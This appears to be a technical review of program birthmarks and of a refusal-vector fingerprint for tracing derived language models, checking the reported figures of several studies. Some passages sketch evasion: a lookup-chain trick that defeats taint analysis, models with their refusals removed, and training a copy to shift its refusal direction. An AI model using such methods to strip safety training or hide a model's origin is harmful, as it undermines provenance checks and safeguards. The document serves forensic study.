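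2. Record the result of each arithmetic, logical or shift instruction that uses marked data. Leave out instructions that only move data, and leave out memory addresses, which can change from run to run.
3. Do this for five versions of the original, which the same compiler produces at five optimisation levels. Keep the longest sequence of values that occurs in all five in the same order, with or without other values in between.
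4. Run the suspect program on the same input and record its values.
5. Calculate the share of the original's sequence that reappears, in order, in the suspect's values.

An examiner needs the original program's source code for step 3, but not the suspect program's. Added values can't lower this share.

Step 3 guarantees a perfect score for any version that the same compiler produces at one of the five levels. When the researchers compared each of five XML parsers with its own versions at these levels, they got 1.0 every time, but this guaranteed result is not evidence of resilience.

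Other compilers are a better test. The researchers compiled gzip, bzip2 and the audio encoder oggenc with the Tiny C Compiler and with Open Watcom at 20 settings. Gzip and bzip2 scored 100%. Oggenc scored 92% with the Tiny C Compiler and an average of 95% with Open Watcom. Unrelated programs scored between 0% and 11%.

Off-the-shelf obfuscators also barely lowered the scores. The same three programs still scored 95% to 100% after Thicket, a commercial tool for rewriting C source code, obfuscated them. Scores were 100% after control-flow flattening, which removes the code's original structure by putting the pieces of a program into one loop that uses a counter to select which piece runs next.

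The researchers also tested JLex, a Java program that generates code for splitting text into tokens. They altered it with 34 SandMark obfuscations, one at a time, and converted the results to native programs. They compared the 34 versions on 20 inputs each, and all 680 comparisons gave a similarity score of 1.0. A version with eight control-flow obfuscations, one with seven data obfuscations, and one from Zelix KlassMaster at its most aggressive settings also scored 1.0. JLex scored at most 0.19 against 19 other programs.

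A program's original values can still appear when it runs after its data has been obfuscated. Suppose an obfuscator stores y + x instead of y in the factorial program. The program has to subtract x to recover y before each multiplication and add x again afterwards, so the values 1, 2, 6, 24 and 120 still appear, among others. An encoding that lets the program calculate without recovering y would hide them. One candidate is residue coding, which represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers. Jhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss the original values in that case, but they consider the encoding's overhead too high for general use and know of no available tool that applies it.

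Swapping two independent calculations is easier, and it can lower the score because the method requires the values to appear in the same order. The researchers therefore developed a second version, which links each value to the values the program used to compute it and compares paths through the resulting graph. A program can't compute 120 from 24 before it has 24, so the order along a path is fixed. Both versions scored 1.0 on all 34 obfuscated copies of JLex, so the test couldn't show that the graph helps against reordering.

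They also tested the graph on changes from real development, using three releases of the GCC compiler. The two later releases scored 0.92 against each other. The older one scored 0.68 and 0.72 against them, probably because GCC's developers had since replaced its parser.

These tests all used x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and compilers that are now more than a decade old. The prototype records values of at most 32 bits. Modern compilers often use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, so the method would probably need a different recorder to handle those instructions.

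### Sequences of key instructions

Tian and colleagues select instructions in a similar way but record their names instead of their results. A key instruction computes a new value and works on data derived from the input. Their birthmark, DYKIS, counts how often each sequence of k key instructions occurs in a run, and the similarity of two birthmarks is the cosine between their counts.

For example, the instructions add, rol, and, add, rol (where rol rotates the bits of a number) contain the pair add–rol twice and the pairs and–add and rol–and once each. If another program has and–sub twice, add–rol once and rol–and once, the cosine is (2 · 1 + 1 · 1)/(√6 · √6) = 0.5.

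The scores depend heavily on which instructions are included. Differently compiled versions of the checksum program md5sum scored only 0.30 on average with all instructions outside the system libraries, and 0.79 with only key instructions. When the researchers also included the system libraries, md5sum scored 0.9 against cksum, a different checksum program, because instructions from the same libraries made up much of both recordings.

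The researchers set k = 4 and ε = 0.25 for their main tests. They compiled bzip2 and gzip with GCC and LLVM at three optimisation levels, with and without debug information. All pairs of versions scored above 0.75, so the test recognised them all as copies. The lowest scores were 0.796 for bzip2 and 0.812 for gzip.

The researchers conclude that the compiler matters more than the optimisation level. This holds for gzip, where the level made no difference, but not always for bzip2. The bzip2 versions that GCC compiled at levels 1 and 2 scored 0.823 against each other, while the level 2 versions from GCC and LLVM scored 0.964. Debug information had no effect on either program.

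Moving to another operating system lowered the scores more. The researchers compared Linux versions of eight programs, compiled with GCC, with Windows versions from Microsoft's compiler. Most scores were above 0.75, but they ranged from 0.601 for OpenSSL's SHA program to 0.997 for its MD5 program. MD5 and SHA are standard methods for computing a short checksum of a file. The researchers attribute the differences to code that depends on the operating system.

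Applying one SandMark obfuscation at a time to seven Java programs lowered the similarity below 0.75 in only one case, to 0.738. Combined obfuscations and commercial tools lowered it further in two cases. A calculator program scored 0.592 after obfuscation with DashO, and Antlr, a parser generator, scored 0.599 after several SandMark obfuscations of its control flow. Both scores are inconclusive. All the other versions that still worked scored above 0.89.

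### When independent programs match

To test credibility, Tian and colleagues compared 15 programs for compression, checksums and viewing images, which gave 105 pairs. Ten pairs scored above 0.25, and all ten consisted of programs for the same kind of task. Three scored above 0.75, which the test counts as copying:

- The compression programs gzip and zip scored 0.811. Both use code from the library zlib, so the match reflects shared code. The runtime-value method gave this pair 1.0.
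- The image viewers pho and qiv scored 0.930 because they rely on many of the same image libraries.
- The programs md5sum and OpenSSL MD5 scored 0.927 because both implement MD5.

The match between the two MD5 programs is the most serious problem for credibility. The MD5 standard prescribes a series of additions and rotations, so independently written programs have much the same key instructions. Birthmarks based on runtime values would probably have the same problem, since correct MD5 programs compute many of the same intermediate results. Jhi and colleagues compared MD5 programs only with programs for other tasks, so they did not test this.

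Shared libraries are easier to handle because an examiner can leave them out of the recording. Jhi and colleagues do this by default with libraries that a program loads separately. For the image viewers, however, excluding them would leave very few instructions to compare.

### Packing and virtualisation

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the code in memory when the program starts. This changes the file enough to defeat most static birthmarks, but the original instructions still run.

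Dynamic birthmarks should therefore survive packing, and Tian and colleagues found that key instructions do. On Linux, every program packed with UPX scored above 0.75. On Windows, they applied six packers to seven programs, and every version they managed to pack scored 1.0. They also used binobf, an obfuscator designed to mislead tools that reconstruct instructions from a program file. It made bzip2, gzip and md5sum 18 to 94 times larger, but they still scored 0.778, 1.0 and 0.999, respectively.

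Virtualisation tools such as Themida and Code Virtualizer go further by translating a program into a custom instruction set and adding an interpreter to run it. The original machine instructions no longer run, so a birthmark based on key instructions would mostly record the interpreter's instructions and would probably change considerably.

Runtime values are more likely to survive, because the interpreter still has to multiply 24 by 5 and get 120. Jhi and colleagues suggest that their method may work against such tools, but they left testing this to future work.

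### Programs with several threads

Multithreading disturbs birthmarks based on key instructions as well as those based on system calls. When Tian and colleagues ran the same small program repeatedly on the same input, the similarity between runs was 1.0 with one or two threads, 0.97 with four, 0.71 with six and 0.47 with eight.

If n threads each take k steps, the steps can occur in (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ orders. Two threads with three steps each allow 20 orders, and eight such threads allow about 4 × 10¹⁷.

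The order within each thread is much more stable, so the researchers split the recording by thread and compute a birthmark for each thread. They either pool these birthmarks or pair the threads of one program with those of the other to maximize total similarity. They also remove system calls that depend on timing, such as those that threads use to wait for each other.

In a separate study, Tian, Liu and colleagues based birthmarks only on system calls related to threads, which scheduling affects less.

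The researchers split each system-call recording by thread and compared versions of 11 programs built with different compilers and settings. Most similarity scores were above 0.9, and most were above 0.7 after obfuscation or packing. The researchers ran each program four times on every input and used the most similar pair of runs. This compensates for scheduling differences between runs, but it can also raise the scores of independent programs.

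### Runs that miss the copied code

A dynamic birthmark can miss copied code that doesn't run during the test. The Windows study, for example, compared only how the editors start up and shut down, not how they edit song information. If someone put Super Tag Editor's editing code into a new program with its own windows, the two programs would probably look independent in this test.

Tian and colleagues average the scores from several inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was at most 0.11 for any pair of programs. However, they tested only compression and checksum programs, which run much the same code on any file. An image viewer has separate code for each image format, so its scores could vary much more. An input that causes an error can also make two independent programs look too similar, because both may run the same standard error-handling routine.

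The examiner also has to give both programs the same input, which may be impossible if someone has copied only part of a program. Jhi and colleagues give the example of a computer vision library that the original program uses to recognise faces and the suspect program uses to recognise movements. When both programs can take the same input, an examiner can mark the part of the original that the copier probably took and search for its values in the suspect program's recording. The researchers proposed this but didn't test it thoroughly. DYKIS has no such mode and gives low scores when only a small part of a program was copied.

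Comparing programs without running them avoids the problem of inputs. One approach converts each short stretch of instructions into a formula for its results and uses a theorem prover to check whether two formulas are equivalent. This check can recognise, for example, that a shift and an addition can both double a number. The approach then looks for long series of equivalent stretches in the two programs. Jhi and colleagues consider it resilient to obfuscation but very slow. It also has difficulty with jumps whose destination the program calculates while it runs.

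### Deliberate evasion

The table gives the lowest reported similarity between a program and its altered versions. The studies used different programs and measures, so the numbers can't be used to rank the birthmarks.

| Birthmark | Recompilation | Off-the-shelf obfuscators | Packers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of Windows calls | 0.92 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Frequency of Windows calls | 0.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
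| Runtime values | 0.91 | 0.95 | Not tested |
| Key instructions | 0.79 (an average, for md5sum), or 0.60 between Linux and Windows | 0.59 | Above 0.75 |
| System calls, split by thread | Most above 0.9 | Most above 0.7 | Most above 0.7 |

The obfuscators in these tests don't target any particular birthmark. A copier who wants to defeat runtime values or key instructions could attack the taint analysis that both depend on. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the copier replaces a statement that copies an input value into x with a chain of checks that sets x to 0 if the input is 0, to 1 if the input is 1, and so on for every possible value. The result is the same, but x now gets its value from a constant, so ordinary taint analysis doesn't mark it, and all later calculations with x disappear from the birthmark.

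This takes only 256 cases for a single byte, and a copier could apply it to each byte as the program reads it. The program would run more slowly, but its later calculations wouldn't have to change. An examiner can respond by also marking values that depend on a comparison with the input. Tian and colleagues expect such improvements to reduce the problem, but they didn't test the attack or the defence.

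## The refusal-vector study of fine-tuned, merged and quantised models

The refusal-vector fingerprint relies on the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which developers train into most chatbots, whereas birthmarks of native programs rely on what a program has to do however it is compiled. Xu and Sheng introduced the fingerprint in February 2026 and tested it mainly on models that other people had altered and shared on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing model weights.

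### The refusal direction

The idea comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average hidden state for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones.

This produces many vectors, one for each layer at each of several positions at the end of the prompt. The researchers used further prompts to select the vector that affected refusals most and other behaviour least. Adding it to the hidden states made models refuse harmless requests. One model wouldn't list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the vector made models refuse less, so it helps cause refusals.

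Later studies complicated this result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Refusals for safety reasons resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that the model can't do. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that Zhao and colleagues separated the signal for a request's harmfulness, which appears within the request, from the signal for refusal, which appears just after it.

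A vector can serve as a fingerprint if it stays similar in derived models and differs between unrelated ones, even if it is unclear what causes refusals.

### From hidden states to a fingerprint

Xu and Sheng use about 5,000 harmful prompts, H, from safety tests and 5,000 harmless prompts, S, from general collections of instructions and chats. Let z_ℓ(p) be the hidden state at layer ℓ for the last token of prompt p. They compute the fingerprint in four steps:

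1. At each layer, average the hidden states for each set of prompts: μ_ℓ(H) = (1/|H|) Σ z_ℓ(h) and μ_ℓ(S) = (1/|S|) Σ z_ℓ(s).
2. Take the difference and scale it to length 1. This is the refusal direction at that layer: r_ℓ = (μ_ℓ(H) − μ_ℓ(S)) / ‖μ_ℓ(H) − μ_ℓ(S)‖.
3. Average the refusal directions of the middle layers: f = (1/n) Σ r_ℓ, where n is the number of layers included.
4. Scale the result to length 1. This is the refusal vector: f̂ = f/‖f‖.

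The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors.

Suppose a model has two layers and each hidden state has two numbers. If the average hidden state at the first layer is (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the direction at the second layer is (1, 0), the average of the two directions is (0.8, 0.4), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.45). A derived model with the vector (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.89 to the original model's vector.

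Xu and Sheng use the middle 90% of the layers, to avoid those closest to the input and output. Their formula leaves out one layer at each end of a 32-layer model, and none in Gemma 2B, which has 18. They also report that identification works equally well with 30% to 70% of the layers, but that range doesn't include the 90% used in the main tests. The number of prompts matters little, since the vector from 500 prompts has a cosine similarity of more than 0.98 with the one from the full set.

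Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they don't check that their vector affects refusals. Their harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, so the two sets probably also differ in style and length, and the vector may partly capture those differences. They also don't say whether they put the prompts into the format that marks the end of a user's message. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the format could determine whether the last token mainly represents harmfulness or refusal.

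### Comparing short hashes

A refusal vector can have thousands of numbers, so Xu and Sheng also convert it into a hash, a short code that two parties can compare without exchanging the vectors. They use SimHash, which draws random planes through the origin and records one bit for each plane to show which side the vector lies on. If two hashes of k bits differ in d places, the adjusted score is 1 − 2d/k. This is 1 for identical hashes and about 0 for perpendicular vectors.

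A random plane separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the expected score is 1 − 2θ/π. For example, a merged version of Gemma 2B had a cosine of 0.718 with its parent, an angle of about 44.1°. The probability of separation is then 44.1/180 ≈ 0.245, which gives an expected score of 1 − 2 × 0.245 = 0.51, while Xu and Sheng report 0.591.

All seven quantised models have reported hash scores below the expected values, and six of the seven merged models have scores above them. For the quantised Mixtral model, the reported score is 0.841 and the expected score is 0.925. Random planes cause some error, but those errors should go in both directions within each group.

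The hashes in some of the tests also seem to be shorter than stated, which would make weak similarities harder to detect. Xu and Sheng say they use 512 bits, which would give scores in steps of 1/256. But all 43 scores they list for pairs of Llama offspring and pairs of unrelated models are multiples of 1/64, the step size for 128 bits. With 512 bits, only about a quarter of the scores would be multiples of 1/64. The scores of the unrelated models also vary about as much as chance predicts for 128 bits, which is twice as much as it predicts for 512.

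### Similarity between parents and their descendants

The table lists the cosine similarities between seven parent models and their altered versions.

| Parent model | Quantised | Low-rank adapter | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.989 | 0.941 | 0.907 | 0.718 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.992 | 0.928 | 0.882 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.981 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.730 | 0.779 |
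| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.993 | 0.795 | 0.934 | 0.680 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.991 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 0.785 |

Quantisation had the least effect. The quantised version of Llama 3.1 8B stores most weights in four bits, which allow only 16 values, but its similarity to the parent was 0.982. Rounding errors go in different directions and probably largely cancel out when the method averages over thousands of prompts and many layers.

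Similarity varied much more after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a medical model, had a similarity of 0.730, lower than that of the merged model from the same parent. TsinghuaC3I's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical* describes training the model on 410,000 examples and then on more than 100,000 preferences between answers. Xu and Sheng label this as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the preference training could also have changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

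The adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, which NVIDIA trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe, had a similarity of 0.961. The refusal vector therefore survived training on a closely related distinction, at least when only an adapter was trained.

Xu and Sheng overstate these results in two places. They write that standard derivatives exceed 0.80, but 10 of the 28 scores are lower, including those of all seven merged models. They also write that similarity stays above 0.9 under fine-tuning and quantisation, but four of the seven fine-tuned models score lower. The lower scores don't undermine identification if unrelated models score near zero, but a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9 would miss many derived models.

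### A merge of two families

When a model has been merged, it can be unclear which original model a fingerprint should identify. Xu and Sheng give two different names for their merged version of Llama 3.1 8B. One closely matches the name of *MistLlama-0.1*, which the Hugging Face user gowtham58 made by merging Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a model from a different company. Its weight files total 14.5 gigabytes, or about 7.2 billion weights at two bytes each, which is the size of Mistral 7B, not Llama 3.1 8B.

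If this is the model in the study, Llama is only one of its two parents. A test that returns only the best match for each model can't detect the other parent. In a dispute over a merged model, an examiner would have to compare each possible parent separately and allow for more than one match.

The merge scores are close to what a simple calculation predicts for two unrelated parents. If a vector lies halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, its cosine with each is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. But averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their hidden states, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Merges of models from the same family should usually score higher, since their parents' vectors are similar.

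### Unrelated models and different coordinates

To test credibility, Xu and Sheng compared eight models of similar size from separate families, including Mistral, Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The cosines of the 28 pairs ranged from −0.018 to 0.031. Their absolute values average 0.012, slightly above Xu and Sheng's stated upper limit of 0.01, but the difference does not matter in practice.

Chance alone would produce such scores. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of many models of this size. The reported cosines typically have a magnitude of 0.015. Even a cosine of 0.3 would be far too high to arise by chance.

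Unrelated models could refuse in similar ways and still get these scores. Training starts from random weights, so the numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models, and two models can represent the same distinction along different directions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the refusal directions of two models had a cosine of only 0.01. After the researchers fitted a map between their hidden states, the cosine on fresh data was 0.95. The researchers warn that such a map can make even a random direction look similar, with cosines of up to 0.515, but fitting it to mismatched data gave only 0.17.

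The fingerprint may therefore work because derived models inherit their parents' coordinates, not because refusals are distinctive. A vector that points from questions about cooking to questions about sport might separate model families just as well. Xu and Sheng consider it an advantage to base the fingerprint on safety behaviour, but they didn't test a vector unrelated to safety.

Xu and Sheng also don't explain how they calculated some of their cosines. A cosine requires two vectors with the same number of entries. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model built on Qwen2.5 7B gives a hidden state of 3,584 entries. According to *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), hidden states in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have 4,096. Xu and Sheng nevertheless report cosines between Qwen2.5 and models with 4,096-entry hidden states, so they must have shortened,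 extended or otherwise transformed some of the vectors.

Hashing the vectors doesn't make models of different sizes comparable. SimHash uses random planes with as many dimensions as the vector, so models of different sizes need different planes. Their hashes can have the same number of bits, but comparing them gives a score near zero whether or not the models are related.

### Identifying the family of 76 models

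The largest test used 76 altered models from six families. Xu and Sheng compared each model's hash with the hashes of the six parent models and picked the most similar, which was the correct parent in all 76 cases.

An examiner could probably have done as well by checking the models' size and layout. According to *Small Language Models* (2024), hidden states have 2,048 numbers in Gemma 2B and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584, and the two Llama models have 4,096 and 8,192. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that Falcon 40B has 60 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Mixtral stands out because each of its layers contains eight parallel subnetworks. Quantisation, adapters, ordinary fine-tuning and most merges leave all of these features unchanged.

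Size is a highly resilient trait, but it has little credibility. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Llama 3 8B all have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A matching size is therefore weak evidence of shared origin, though a different size can rule out many candidates. Estimating a model's size may not require its weights. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a method that estimates the size of the hidden state from a model's sampled tokens and their probabilities. For one model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the initial estimate was off by only a few.

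A harder test would use only model families with the same size and layout, and add altered models whose parents aren't on the list. To handle models like these, Xu and Sheng propose rejecting any match with a similarity of 0.2 or less. This threshold correctly rejects all the unrelated pairs in their comparison of eight models, but they chose it after seeing the similarity scores for those pairs.

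The threshold also depends on the measure. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an expected hash score of 0.13, so a hash-based test with the same threshold would reject some models that a cosine-based test accepts.

The study also reports how clear the identifications were, measured by the margin between a model's highest and second-highest similarity. The table compares the average margins with the highest similarities that Xu and Sheng list for each type of change.

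| Change | Average margin | Highest cosine | Highest hash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.951 | 0.993 | 0.875 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.842 | 0.961 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.934 | 0.801 |
| Merging | 0.796 | 0.785 | 0.612 |

A margin can exceed the highest similarity only if the second-highest is negative, which means all five wrong families have negative scores. This can happen occasionally but is unlikely to be the norm. Yet for merged models, the average margin is higher than every listed cosine. The test used hashes, and the average margins also exceed the highest hash scores for all four types of change. Either the unlisted models have much higher similarities than the listed ones, or some of the numbers are wrong.

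Xu and Sheng name at most four of the 76 models, so other researchers can't easily identify the rest. Xu and Sheng say they chose the offspring with the most likes on Hugging Face as of September 2024. The merged model by gowtham58, if it is the one they used, had no likes six months after its upload. NVIDIA (2025) gives January 15, 2025 as the release date of its safety classifier on Hugging Face, so the classifier can't have been selected in September 2024.

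The paper's reference list also contains errors. It attributes *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies how to insert many fingerprints into one model, to Lee and colleagues instead of Nasery, Hayase and colleagues. It also lists two people who weren't involved as coauthors of Arditi. These mistakes don't affect the measurements, but they suggest that nobody checked the paper carefully.

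In a smaller comparison on 48 altered models, HuRef and REEF, two other fingerprints that require the weights, also identified every family. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that their method isn't more accurate, but they see its small size and its connection to safety training as advantages.

### The pruned and "distilled" models

Two further models had much lower similarities when Xu and Sheng compared six descendants of Llama 3.1 8B with one another. The pruned model had cosine similarities of 0.290 to 0.339 with the other five. The model they call distilled had similarities of 0.528 to 0.631 with the quantised, adapted, fine-tuned and merged models. They conclude that pruning removes much of the information in the weights, and that distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the weights.

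The second explanation is wrong for this model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two to three passes through 800,000 examples, most of which came from DeepSeek's larger model R1. Although the model was trained on R1's answers, it is derived from Llama because its weights started from Llama's.

The score therefore shows how extensive fine-tuning affects the fingerprint. A student with no weights from the original model would probably have a similarity near zero, like other unrelated models, but the study doesn't include one.

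The version of Llama that DeepSeek started from also matters. Developers usually first train a base model, which only continues text, and then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. All seven parents in the study are instruction-following versions, but DeepSeek started from the base version. DeepSeek's description, included with Unsloth's copy of the model, *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, confirms this. The model therefore never went through Meta's refusal training. Its cosine of more than 0.5 with Meta's instruction-following version and that version's descendants is a good result for the fingerprint, because it suggests that models keep some similarity even when different companies train them separately from the same base.

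The pruned model also comes from the base version. Neural Magic's *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4* (2024) describes how the company removed two of every four weights in most of the network's matrices, then trained the model on 13 billion tokens to restore its performance. Red Hat (2025) describes the result as a foundation for later fine-tuning and instruction training. So the model's refusal vector may differ because nobody trained it to refuse.

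Evidence from another model makes this plausible. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.155 between the directions of the unpruned base and instruction-following versions of OLMo-3. The study used a single layer and a somewhat different method, so the number may not apply to Llama. But instruction training seems able to change this direction a lot, even though Altaf found that it usually changes the weights very little.

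The study doesn't show how well the fingerprint survives pruning, because Xu and Sheng didn't compare the unpruned base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-following version. If that pair also scored about 0.3, pruning would explain little of the drop.

The pruned model was even harder to recognise by its hash. Its hash scores with the other five ranged from 0.078 to 0.156, all below the proposed threshold of 0.2. Two unrelated models had a score of 0.125, so such scores aren't reliable evidence of a relationship. The cosines of about 0.3 were much clearer evidence, since no unrelated pair exceeded 0.031.

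### Models with refusals removed

Xu and Sheng also tested two models whose makers had removed most of their refusals, and found cosines of 0.475 and 0.502. They conclude that the fingerprint can still identify the family, and that the lower cosine can indicate tampering with a model's safety training.

It's unclear which original model Xu and Sheng compared the two altered models with. Both altered models have Llama 3 8B in their names, and Featherless AI's *johnsutor/mixture-of-llamas-ties*, a page about a merged model, lists the first of them among variants of Llama 3 8B Instruct. But Xu and Sheng's list of parents contains only Llama 3.1. If they used that version, the scores reflect differences between the two releases as well as the removal of refusals. Otherwise, their list is incomplete.

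A cosine of about 0.5 is also a poor sign of tampering. DeepSeek's model scored only slightly higher with some of its relatives, and the pruned model scored lower with all of them, though neither developer had tried to remove refusals. An examiner who finds such a score would need to test how the model responds to harmful requests, which is a more direct way to detect tampering.

### Access to weights and deliberate attacks

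Xu and Sheng consider the main limitation of their method to be that it needs white-box access. They see the method as better suited to regulators that can require developers to submit their models, and to platforms that already host the weights.

Xu and Sheng suggest that in other cases a developer could publish a hash of a model's refusal vector with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the hash comes from the model's weights without revealing them. Anyone could then compare the published hashes of two models. Xu and Sheng describe this as a theoretical framework and expect such proofs to be difficult to apply to models with billions of weights. The developer of a copied model would also have to cooperate, and the proof would have to show that the published hash belongs to the model that actually answers users.

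Xu and Sheng also haven't tested the fingerprint against anyone who knows how it works and tries to change it. The public models in their study were made for other purposes, such as answering medical questions or running on cheaper hardware. Even the people who removed refusals wanted to change the model's behaviour and had no reason to hide its origin. An opponent could train a copy to move its refusal vector away from the parent's while keeping the model useful. Xu and Sheng mention this possibility and leave it to future work.

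## Other measurements of how refusal directions move in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often makes chat models more willing to help with harmful requests. Researchers who want to prevent this, and who had no stake in whether refusal directions can identify a model, have measured how far the directions move during training. They report cosine similarities from 0.18 to 1.00, usually measured at single layers, whereas Xu and Sheng average over many.

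### Drift during training

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with low-rank adapters. They made ten passes (epochs) over 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, and recomputed the refusal direction at every layer during training.

The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The researchers suggest that this is because the model makes its largest errors at the start, which cause the largest weight changes. In the two Llama models, the drift grew with depth. In Qwen2, it was greatest in the middle layers but also strong in the deep layers.

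Du and colleagues reduced the drift by penalizing changes in r · x during training, where r is the original refusal direction at a layer and x is the hidden state of a training token. The models still learned the task, and Llama 2 solved 66.2% of the test problems with the penalty, compared with 66.0% without it. A copier could try the reverse and reward the model for moving the direction, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

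Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in turn on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples for each task. After all three tasks, the refusal direction at one layer had an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.737 for Mistral and 0.891 for Llama. Both values fall within the range of 0.681 to 0.934 that Xu and Sheng report for fine-tuned models.

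The hidden states themselves can change much less. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. The cosine similarity between the model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.96 at each of three layers.

A refusal direction can rotate by a large angle while the hidden states barely change, because it is the difference between two average hidden states and subtraction removes what they share. Suppose the average is (10, 1) for harmful prompts and (10, 0) for harmless ones, so the refusal direction is (0, 1). If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (11, 0) and the harmless average stays the same, the new direction is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the old one, even though the old and new harmful averages have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

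Chopra also found larger changes in the same fine-tuned models using a sparse autoencoder, which describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. The cosines were as low as 0.557.

### Public models compared with their parents

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, designed a small weight change to restore refusals in models that other people had fine-tuned. They also compared the refusal directions of 20 public models with those of their families' chat versions, at one middle layer. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for relatives of Llama 3.2 1B, 0.71 to 0.98 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.21 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.57 to 1.00 for Qwen3.5 27B.

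Eleven of the 20 models scored above 0.9. The table lists the seven that scored lowest. The weight change is how much one matrix in the same layer differs from the chat version's, as a percentage of the chat version's weights.

| Model | How its makers trained it | Weight change | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama 3.2 1B) | Adapter trained on safety data, using example answers and then preferences | 18.3% | 0.18 |
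| hh_harmful (Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 5.5% | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base version | No chat training | 18.3% | 0.40 |
| code-instruct (Llama 3.2 1B) | Low-rank adapter trained on coding examples | 18.3% | 0.41 |
| Abliterated (Qwen3.5 27B) | Adapter that removes refusals | 4.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Reinforcement learning on the use of software tools | 0.1% | 0.71 |
| Uncensored (Llama 3.1 8B) | Adapter that removes refusals | 0.3% | 0.77 |

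Three of these models, including the base version, differ from the Llama 3.2 1B chat version by exactly 18.3%, so the other two, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, probably started from the base version. If so, their low scores largely reflect the difference between the base and chat versions, not drift from the chat version during fine-tuning.

The same may be true of hh_harmful. Its maker also fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on that dataset, and that model changed by only 0.2% and scored 0.98. The Llama model's much larger change would make sense if it started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but Han and Takahashi didn't include that version, so their data isn't enough to confirm this.

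Aegis-SFT-DPO scored even lower than the base version, so its own training probably moved the direction as well. The gap between its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts was only about a tenth of the chat version's. When the gap is this small, accidental differences between the two sets of prompts can affect the direction much more. Scaling the direction to length 1 hides the small gap, so an examiner should also check the length before scaling.

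The size of the weight change predicts the cosine poorly. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's weights changed by 0.1% and its cosine was 0.71, while the weights of a coding model based on Qwen3.5 27B changed by 9.3% and its cosine was 0.98.

### Base models and their chat versions

The refusal directions of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B have a cosine of 0.40. This is higher than the 0.155 reported for OLMo-3, but both are far below the scores of most fine-tuned models. Chat training can evidently turn the refusal direction more than most later fine-tuning does.

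The pruned Llama model in Xu and Sheng's study, which came from a base version, scored about 0.3, between these two base-to-chat cosines. The Qwen coding model that scored 0.98 was also pruned and retrained, but starting from the chat version. Pruning therefore doesn't necessarily destroy the direction, although the two companies may have removed very different amounts.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B three kinds of chat training. They trained one version of each on example answers, one on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and one on pairs of better and worse answers. The data were otherwise similar.

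All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different direction. The directions from training on example answers and on pairs stayed closest to each other. In Gemma's late layers, for instance, the cosine between them fell from 0.8 to 0.72. The directions in the versions trained to reason were more distinct in all three families.

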